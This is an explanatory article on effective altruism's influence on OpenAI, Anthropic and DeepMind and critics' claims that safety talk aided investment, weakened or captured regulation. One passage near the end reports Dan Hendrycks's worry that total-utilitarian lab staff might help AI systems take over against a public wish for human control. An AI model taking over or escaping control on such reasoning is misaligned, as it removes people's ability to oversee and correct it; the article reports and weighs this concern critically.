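# Effective altruism's influence on AI labs, and the criticism that it served as cover for investment and lobbying

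## What effective altruism is and how it met the AI companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. It began around 2009 with donations to health charities in poor countries. Within a decade, some of its members and its largest donors saw advanced artificial intelligence as one of the gravest dangers facing humanity, and they devoted money and careers to preventing a catastrophe. Some of that effort went into the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and, less directly, DeepMind. Critics argue that the companies benefited because a moral purpose attracted investors and staff and gave lobbyists a respectable way to argue their case.

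### From a pledge to a method

In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities. The idea came partly from Peter Singer, the Australian ethicist who has argued since the 1970s that distance does not weaken the duty to help. According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can that November for people who would do the same. Members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year, pledging $21 million, and the society has since grown to more than 10,000 members, who have given more than $307 million.

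The name "effective altruism" came two years after the pledge. Seventeen people who were setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism chose it by vote on 3 December 2011, according to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). MacAskill defines effective altruism as two projects: working out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and acting on the answer. The definition imposes no duty to give, and in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted it to leave out any demand for sacrifice. It counts everyone's wellbeing equally, though only as a working assumption. It also names no cause, which explains much of what followed. MacAskill's list of the movement's achievements in 2016 includes bednets for 6.5 million children, 360 million hens spared from cages, and a push to make AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research.

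Effective altruists usually choose among such different causes by weighing importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker aligned with the movement, explains importance as the scale and severity of a problem, neglectedness as whether it already gets enough attention and resources, and tractability as the likelihood that more resources would bring real progress. Neglectedness is the unusual criterion, because it can rank a terrible problem with many funders below a lesser one with none, on the grounds that early money tends to achieve more than late money. Lead poisoning is the sort of case Coefficient Giving favours most. A Washington Post article featured on its site put the toll at 1.5 million or more deaths a year, and annual funding to tackle it in developing countries at $15 million.

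The test can cover future harm as well as present suffering. The longer guidance on judging importance from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) counted a lower chance of global catastrophe as a benefit, alongside higher incomes and better health. The test can also guide careers as well as donations. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* applies nearly the same questions to choosing a career and adds one about personal fit. A reader who followed that advice and ranked AI risk first might well apply for a job at an AI company.

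### Longtermism and the arithmetic of extinction

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), arguing that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. On this view, the risks of human extinction and of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, known as existential risks, matter most because either outcome would last.

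The argument runs on expected value, which means the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Here is a small example in which every number is invented. A donor has $1 million. A proven health charity saves one life for each $5,000, so the gift would save 200 people. A research group asks for the same million, and the donor believes that its work would cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. If humanity survives, another 100 billion people will live. The expected gain from the research is then

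100,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10,000 lives,

or fifty times what the health charity achieves, even though the research will almost certainly make no difference at all.

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on bednets with spending to reduce the risk from AI. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by a hundredth. The spending would therefore lower the risk by one in 100,000. Even on the lowest of their three estimates of the future population, 10^14 people, $100 spent this way would save an expected 100 lives, about 4,000 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

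The standard objection is that the answer depends on guessed probabilities. If the research in the invented example cut the risk by one in a billion instead, its expected gain would drop to 100 lives and the health charity would be the better choice, yet a donor could not find out by experiment which of the two figures is right. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they have some sympathy with the complaint that they are merely reporting their own probabilities. They reply that some guesses are still unreasonable. To make bednets the better choice, they lower the chance of an AI catastrophe to 0.001 per cent, assume that $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance, and keep the smallest future population. They think nobody could sensibly hold all three assumptions at once, though they call the question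 contentious.

The reply is more convincing about the size of the danger than about the effect of the money. Greaves and MacAskill can at least cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 per cent. Nothing similar supports the assumption about what $1 billion buys. The calculation also assumes that the spending helps. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to hold that safety funding is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is a fair general presumption, but a grant that hastened a dangerous technology would count as a harm, multiplied by the same enormous number. Money and talent that went to AI companies could plausibly have had that effect.

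Greaves and MacAskill's case also stakes a lot on tiny probabilities, which they regard as one of the more likely reasons it could fail. A society might reasonably act on a chance of one in 100,000, but on the same assumptions, a private donor with $10,000 changes the odds by about one in ten billion.

If the same calculation counts only the eight billion people now alive and uses the cautious 0.1 per cent risk, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 expected lives. That is fewer than bednets save, so at that level of risk the case for putting AI first depends on counting future people. With the surveyed researchers' estimate of 5 per cent, the figure rises to 0.4, well ahead of bednets, and someone who thinks the danger is that large can put AI first without being a longtermist.

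AI safety, as the term is used in this dispute, is the research and policy field that tries to prevent harm from AI, mainly catastrophic harm. AI ethics studies present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The fields overlap, since a system that ignores its users' intentions can cause either kind of harm. But they developed with different funders and priorities, and much of the criticism of effective altruism comes from people in AI ethics.

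### Who counts as an effective altruist

Fear of superintelligent machines is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped start the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and had argued by 2003 that a utilitarian should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. This older circle had developed most of the argument about extinction before anyone signed Ord's pledge.

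Rationalists are another distinct group, though Yudkowsky links them to the older circle. Their community formed around blogs, above all LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009. They share an interest in clear thinking, including probability, cognitive bias and how to hold true beliefs. Many worry about AI, but they are not necessarily effective altruists, since a rationalist need not give to charity, and an effective altruist who works on malaria may never have read LessWrong.

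In practice, the groups share people. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute. MacAskill's list of those who endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition includes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did so in a personal capacity, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies.

This overlap is why critics and defenders measure the movement's influence so differently. DeepMind is the clearest example, because its co-founder Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of advanced AI in 2008, before effective altruism had a name or a pledge. If the older circle counts as part of the movement, its ideas were present at the start of all three labs, but DeepMind's founding has to be excluded if only people who adopted the label count.

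Critics generally prefer the broad count, which can become absurd. Greaves and MacAskill include Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among those who have voiced concern about advanced AI, but that concern doesn't make either man a product of the movement. Defenders prefer the narrow count, which has become less reliable over time. The label has been a disadvantage since the scandals of recent years, and many people who once used it now say only that they work on AI safety.

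Surveys do not show how many effective altruists work at a given AI company. The movement's 2017 survey was open to anyone and drew 1,843 people. The 2024 survey that Forlini cites in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) found that respondents were 68.8 per cent male and 75 per cent white, with an average age of 32. Forlini reports that many adherents have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not what share of the staff they make up. It is sounder to ask whether each alleged link consists of a person's self-description, a donor's money, or an idea that others also held.

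### The organisations and their history

These are the organisations that matter most to the dispute:

- Coefficient Giving, until 2025 Open Philanthropy, advises donors and makes grants, mainly with the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; it has directed over $8 billion since 2014.
- 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, and it now concentrates on AI.
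- The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, supports the movement's community and its conferences.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit research laboratory and grew into one of the largest AI companies.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a rival that former OpenAI employees founded with safety as their stated purpose.
- DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, is now Google DeepMind and builds the Gemini models.

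All three companies are frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable AI models.

Giving What We Can and LessWrong were founded in 2009, DeepMind in 2010, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011, and OpenAI in December 2015. Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up a foundation that soon supported many effective altruist organisations. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The foundation closed, and the movement lost a major funder and much of its reputation. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive,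 Sam Altman, who returned within days. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name as an obstacle to American dominance in AI. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A Scripps News headline gave its valuation as $1.5 trillion (*Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

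A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still gain from saying so, so the accusation of "cover" has to be split into three claims that evidence could support or refute. The investment claim is that effective altruism and the language of safety helped the labs attract capital and staff. The weakening claim is that the same framing prevented binding regulation or steered it away from present harms. The entrenchment claim is that the labs used the framing to seek rules that burden smaller or open-source rivals.

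## The criticism and who makes it

Few critics make all three claims. AI ethics researchers mostly accuse the labs of using talk of extinction to escape regulation, while investors and Trump administration officials accuse the same labs of using it to demand too much regulation. A smaller group shares effective altruists' fear of advanced AI but blames the movement for helping to build it.

### The investment claim

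Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In her essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*, she connects the movement's beliefs to the labs. Many effective altruists have concluded that the world's most pressing problem is stopping an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as good as people at almost any intellectual task, from killing everyone. 80,000 Hours therefore ranked technical safety research and AI governance as its top two careers, and the movement's billionaires paid for projects to prevent the catastrophe. Gebru believes the result was a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

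Only the last step of the argument is hard to establish. It requires that the money and labour sped up the labs' products, and that other investors and engineers were unlikely to do the same work anyway. The first condition is plausible, since research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. The second has to be judged from the financial record rather than from the movement's career advice.

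A cruder version of the claim is that the warnings are advertising, since they suggest that software powerful enough to kill everyone could also run an office. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long sympathised with effective altruism, rejects this theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He also rejects the theories that talk of extinction is meant to distract the press from plagiarism and water use, and that fear lets a few well-connected companies get everyone else banned. These last two are versions of the weakening and entrenchment claims.

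Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist trained in international development, makes the moral case for the investment claim. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), she argues that promises to give away billions later serve to excuse reckless money-making now. Her plainest example is Sam Bankman-Fried, and she admits that Anthropic is a more mixed one. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company refused Pentagon demands to drop its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet it sold shares with a prospectus containing more than 90 pages of warnings to investors about dangers that included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

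The prospectus is weak evidence because American securities law requires companies to disclose material risks. To show laundering, Scharpf would need to name an investor, customer or official who would have objected to Anthropic's conduct but didn't because of the pledge, and she names none. She also has her own complaint about the movement. She has spent two decades building social enterprises in development, and she points out that development economists were running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before effective altruists used the results.

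### The weakening claim

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make the most careful case that longtermist thinking protects companies from regulation. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems on people's rights. They argue that lawmakers who believe AGI is inevitable stop asking which systems a society wants and ask only how to control the one it will get. They add that expected-value calculations treat extinction as worse than any harm confined to people now alive, and leave out rights such as dignity because they have no numerical value.

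AI companies keep their profits if AI stays controllable, and profits won't matter if it becomes uncontrollable and kills everyone. A company can therefore publicly worry about superintelligence without giving anything up in the near term. It can fund safety research, look responsible, and avoid answering for harms such as the emotional manipulation of its users.

This reasoning leaves out the remedies for the risk. A law that required licences, outside tests or a halt to training would cost a lab money at once, whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. Talking about extinction costs a lab little only as long as it leads to nothing more than research and voluntary promises. The argument therefore applies to a company that discusses extinction and resists binding rules to prevent it, but not to one that asks for such rules.

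Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, and they concede that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other. But they suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. In their example, violations of human rights erode democracy, a weaker democracy cannot cooperate, and humanity then fails to deal with an existential threat. They acknowledge that showing such a bias exists would take empirical research. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest in the dispute, since it works on discrimination, elections and labour conditions and complains that the other side receives "outsized resources".

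Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes a narrower argument about the word "safety". He never mentions effective altruism, and criticizes the enthusiasm for safety among governments and large companies after the British AI summit of November 2023. He imagines an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with her race or gender. The software has no bug and nobody has hacked it, so it counts as safe in the usual engineering senses. The applicant has to prove the harm herself, and she may have no evidence unless the system explains its decisions. A safety regime that does not require transparency could therefore give discriminatory software what he calls a "veneer".

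His evidence that this has already affected the law is thin. He contrasts the European Union's draft AI Act of April 2021, in which "safety" mainly meant the safety of people, with a European Parliament press release of December 2023 about ensuring that AI "is safe". But the press release is not the law, and in the same sentence Parliament also promised respect for fundamental rights and democracy.

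Greenwood (2026) gives a comic version of the criticism in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. Greenwood imagines a country that leaves drones unregulated to encourage innovation. It pays no aviation engineers to study collisions with airliners, and instead funds young graduates and drone bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The story captures how many in AI ethics feel about the distribution of research money. But the country in the story leaves drones unregulated because it wants innovation, and it would presumably have done so even if nobody feared the dogs. The claim that such fears weakened regulation is true only if they caused the lack of a law, or at least made a law easier to avoid.

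### The entrenchment claim

The opposite account is that the labs wanted rules and expected to gain from them. In this account, frightened lawmakers write strict laws, which leave the established companies with fewer rivals. A large company can spread the cost of licences, audits and lawyers over billions in revenue that a start-up doesn't have. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and alter, cannot control how people use it, so a law that holds developers responsible for misuse may end open release.

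Three technologists made similar arguments in 2023. The investor Marc Andreessen said that some executives stood to profit from a government-protected cartel. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that large companies stoked fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Each had something to lose from strict rules, because Andreessen and Ng invest in AI start-ups and Meta was giving its own models away.

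In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes that effective altruists lobby for strict licensing, curbs on open models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. But these rules would also bind the labs, and a nonprofit that wants to stop OpenAI is unlikely to be lobbying on its behalf. To show that effective altruism served as cover for the labs' lobbying, critics would need evidence that a company asked for the rules or paid others to ask for them.

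David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for a rush of state bills that he said were hurting start-ups. He made a more specific complaint in July 2026, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). American companies such as Cursor, which makes coding tools, had built products on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Sacks argued that labelling such models as products of stolen intellectual property would scare off American developers, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He describes a real commercial interest, but the argument he objects to is about theft and China, and a company could make it without mentioning extinction or effective altruism.

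### Too little law or too much

The weakening and entrenchment claims cannot both explain the same act. A wish to crush start-ups could explain why a lab supports a licensing bill, but only a wish to avoid binding law could explain why it defeats one. Someone who believes both claims can read anything a lab does as evidence of guilt.

Both can still be true of different companies or different laws. Both can even be true of a single bill, if it adds light duties at national level and removes heavier ones elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, suspected this of a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn of 2026 (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a bill called the Frontier Act. He doubted that it was better than nothing, because it would preempt state laws, meaning that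 a federal law would displace them.

The details of a rule can help distinguish the claim that labs lobby to entrench themselves from the claim that they lobby to weaken regulation. An exemption for small developers is evidence against entrenchment, as is a duty that falls hardest on the company proposing it. Opposition to a rule that would apply only to the largest labs is evidence for the second claim.

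The critics are far apart on regulation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, and no system of official approval. AlgorithmWatch and Deepak P. would regard such light regulation as what the labs were after. Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for anything in return for slowing down. That is a fair challenge to a company that calls its own product dangerous, although a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to its rivals.

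### TESCREAL and the case from AI ethics

The best-known academic attack is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) by Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist circle and has become its most persistent critic. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these are older movements that hoped to improve human beings through technology, settle space or create minds greater than our own. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one family of ideas and argue that it supplies much of the motive for building AGI.

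"The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, traces the values behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. It argues that that movement's racism, ableism and class prejudice survive among the people who build AGI. According to the paper, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". The paper urges researchers to work on defined tasks for which someone can develop safety protocols.

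That recommendation rests on the engineering argument that AGI has "undefined" applications, as Jaiswal (2025) puts it in a summary of the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device against the job it has to do, but a system meant for every job has no defined set of tasks to test against. This argument does not depend on any link to eugenics. The historical argument is less secure, because ideas can outgrow their origins. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, but that history does not discredit the correlation coefficient. Gebru and Torres need to show that the prejudices still influence the labs, which they cannot do just by tracing where the ideas came from.

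The bundle also groups together people who disagree about whether and how fast to build AGI. Some transhumanists want to build it as fast as possible, while some effective altruists want to ban it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's reply that their visions of the future are nearly identical. That may be true of the distant future, but the disagreement about speed matters more for a lawmaker deciding whether to license a model next year.

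In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, published in September, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its stock market listing will send billions of dollars to the movement. In the investment claim, money and prestige flow the other way, from the movement to the company. The two flows would reinforce each other if Anthropic's shareholders now paid for the research and advocacy that make Anthropic look necessary.

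Most of the essay concerns the conduct of the movement's leaders. Torres recounts MacAskill's advice to Bankman-Fried to earn a fortune to give away, and the purchase of an $18.5 million country house near Oxford for events. These episodes bear on whether to trust the leaders, but only distantly on AI law. Torres also makes part of a living from such essays, and in this one asks for 97 more paying subscribers to cover the year's bills. Gebru's institute has its own programme to defend. TIME describes its work on the badly paid people, many in poorer countries, whose labour goes into AI systems. That subject gets less attention whenever discussion turns to machine minds.

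### The attacks from Washington

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic issued new warnings, and President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Officials then criticized effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, its secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, called their ideology "dangerous", as Forlini reports. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was turning into a panic (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)).

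Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), Sankar says they want to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and Sacks placed the movement's organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

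Little of this is evidence for any of the three claims. The officials object chiefly to what effective altruists believe and to the laws that might follow. They also have interests of their own. Forlini writes that the administration fears losing ground to China and fears that a slowdown would sink a stock market dependent on AI shares, and that attacking the movement is a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Hegseth's department had also fallen out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to lift limits on military use. If Anthropic had been courting the government in the hope of friendly rules, it had failed badly by then. The officials had not obviously persuaded the public. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

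Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that the movement was broader than its critics suppose. He told the news agency AFP that global health had for many years received much more money than AI, but conceded that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, which counts against Sankar's description of it as a disciplined vanguard. But a few large donors can still shape a field without giving orders.

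### Critics who share the fear

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want AI companies stopped. On the day of Anthropic's listing, the magazine AI Frontiers published the essay *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). Williams says the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and calls on "humanists" to take the lead. An effective altruist whose friends, employer or donors hold Anthropic shares has a reason to want the company made safer rather than shut down.

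The forum post *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* is angrier. Its author, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives up on effective altruists, describing them as on the industry's "money and glory payroll". One reader reported giving $30,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, partly because of the author's earlier posts. According to another reply, 5 per cent of surveyed forum users want to accelerate AI. That is weak evidence against the charge, because someone who wishes AI were slower can still work at a company that speeds it up.

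These critics make the investment claim but draw the opposite conclusion from Sacks. They don't want to downplay the danger, so what they say about the movement's closeness to the labs deserves some weight, though they too compete for the movement's donors and recruits.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raises a different concern in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He fears that influential people at the labs believe what they say. He argues that many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than people and exist in far greater numbers, this view would favour giving them nearly everything. He cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99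 per cent of resources and humans the rest. Hendrycks thinks these beliefs could be dangerous even if staff don't want humans to go extinct. If the public voted to keep AI under human control permanently, a convinced utilitarian inside a lab might think the loss of future wellbeing too great and help AI systems take over.

The philosophy is coherent, but there is little evidence about staff. Hendrycks lists personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and founders of the movement, and quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept replacement by morally superior machines. That is one person's estimate for the whole profession. Membership of the movement also does not imply total utilitarianism, because MacAskill's definition treats equal concern for everyone's wellbeing as only a working assumption. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025) reports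 that Hendrycks's critics point to $6.6 million in funding from effective altruist organisations and to his role as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a rival of the labs he accuses.

### Deceit, belief and effect

All three claims come in different strengths, and a critic who has evidence for the mildest often writes as if it proved the harshest.

| Claim | Deliberate deceit | Sincere belief that pays | Useful effect, whatever anyone believed |
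|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Executives exaggerate the danger to impress investors and recruits | Executives mean their warnings, which also bring in money and staff | Investors and engineers choose the labs because the mission appeals to them |
| Weakening | Executives raise extinction to keep lawmakers away from present harms | Executives think extinction matters more and say so, and other harms get less attention | Lawmakers neglect present harms because extinction dominates the debate |
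| Entrenchment | Lobbyists cite a danger they do not believe in so as to burden rivals | Lobbyists seek rules they think necessary, and rivals find them harder to bear | Safety rules favour large companies, whoever proposed them |

Deceit is the hardest charge to prove because proof requires a private statement that contradicts a public one. Weiss-Blatt comes closest in her Techdirt article, which quotes old forum discussions at length. In 2011 an influential member advised the project that became 80,000 Hours to talk about "lives saved" in public and let committed members hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". Alexander agreed in 2015 that supporters of AI charities should be "kind of quiet" about the subject in public. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned from the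 start to mislead donors and recruits.

The quotations show that some influential members hid their priorities from newcomers, and anyone who joined to fight malaria could reasonably feel cheated. It is less clear whether the founders had a common plan, and Weiss-Blatt herself cites a 2019 guide that urged members to mention a range of causes so that nobody would feel misled. More importantly for the labs, the evidence counts against the idea that the fear was a pretence, because these people took the danger seriously among themselves but played it down in public. A company trying to attract investment would exaggerate the danger in public and dismiss it in private.

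A person can also sincerely believe a warning that others helped to stage. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that more than 100 million people read within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that an organised network helped to stage the resignation, but he calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt". Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, which also suggests he was sincere. Goertzel has his own stake in the debate, as he has spent decades trying to build AGI.

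Even a sincere belief can do harm if it encourages risk-taking. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport considers whether commercial pressure led OpenAI to act negligently in pursuit of a good score on a hacking test. He says an upcoming share sale may have played a part, but thinks the staff probably excused the risk as a step towards superintelligence.

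Judging a claim about effects requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but not knowing what anyone intended. The comparison might be how much capital a lab would have raised without its safety mission, or what lawmakers would have done about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. Much of the AI ethics literature is most persuasive about effects, even where it uses words such as "evade" that imply intent.

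### The general replies

Defenders of the movement usually begin by pointing out that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worrying about extinction years before any of the three labs existed. Alexander adds that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This makes it very hard to believe that the leaders invented the danger as marketing. It doesn't weaken the milder versions of the criticism, because people can come to profit from a belief they have long and sincerely held.

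Alexander's other main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics rather than company employees. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Some academics in the field hope for grants or jobs from the labs, and some may have picked up the worry from effective altruism. Still, a corporate plot is unlikely to explain why so many of them share it.

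The AI industry is also divided over extinction risk. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". A company can profit at least as easily from denying a danger as from announcing it, and denial does not invite lawmakers to halt the product.

The last reply is that a financial motive does not make a claim false. A maker of smoke alarms gains from news reports about house fires, but the fires are real. Likewise, the labs' profits do not show that the risk from AI is imaginary, and Sacks's investments do not show that he is wrong about Anthropic. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take someone's word. Anyone can check an argument about superintelligence, but the public often depends on a lab's own account of how its models behaved in tests. In those cases, the lab's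 financial interest is a good reason to ask for independent inspection.

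## How safety talk could serve a company: the theories

Companies usually oppose rules that cost them money. Economists have long studied the exceptions, in which a company gains because the rules cost its rivals more. Legal scholars have studied how a company's protective technology can help it escape the law. Most of these theories are older than the dispute over effective altruism. They make the three claims testable because each theory implies that companies will do some things and avoid others.

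### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. American oil refiners, for instance, had won import quotas that cost everyone else billions of dollars a year in higher prices. Stigler argued that they sought quotas instead of cash because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that started refining. He therefore expected any industry with political power to try to control who may enter. As another example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

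Stigler's best evidence concerns limits on truck weight, which had a respectable public purpose because heavy trucks damage roads. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s. He compared the states and found looser limits where the roads were better, as that purpose would suggest. But he also found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the train. Protecting the roads cannot explain this difference, since a load does the same damage in either case. A critic should look for clauses in an AI safety bill that its stated purpose similarly cannot explain.

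Stigler's famous sentence is too strong. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, and Stigler allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that he didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version of the theory, which Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, offered later. A rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can afford the trials far more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. An AI law could likewise be worth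 having and still help the largest labs.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry that wants protection still needs a reason that voters will accept. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by Bruce Yandle, explained where it can find one. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle had reviewed costly federal regulations and expected businesses to welcome his efforts to cut them. Some industry representatives instead feared that he would succeed.

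Yandle compared their position to that of the bootleggers who supported laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted a day without legal competition. The Baptists supplied the argument politicians could repeat in public, and the bootleggers made money from the result. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other.

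The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It regards many of the advocates as undoubtedly sincere, but argues that their concern makes self-interested lobbying look respectable and therefore politically easier. The resulting rules may burden small firms most. On this account, effective altruism could serve as cover for the labs without anyone in the movement intending it.

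Yandle himself applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the United States Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Yandle thought the appeal "may well be altruistic", but he also saw Altman as a potential bootlegger, since OpenAI would help set the standards for everyone else. The theory is hard to test here because Altman may fill both roles. Observers could tell the original bootleggers from the Baptists because only the Baptists preached. A lab's chief executive would give the same speech from either motive.

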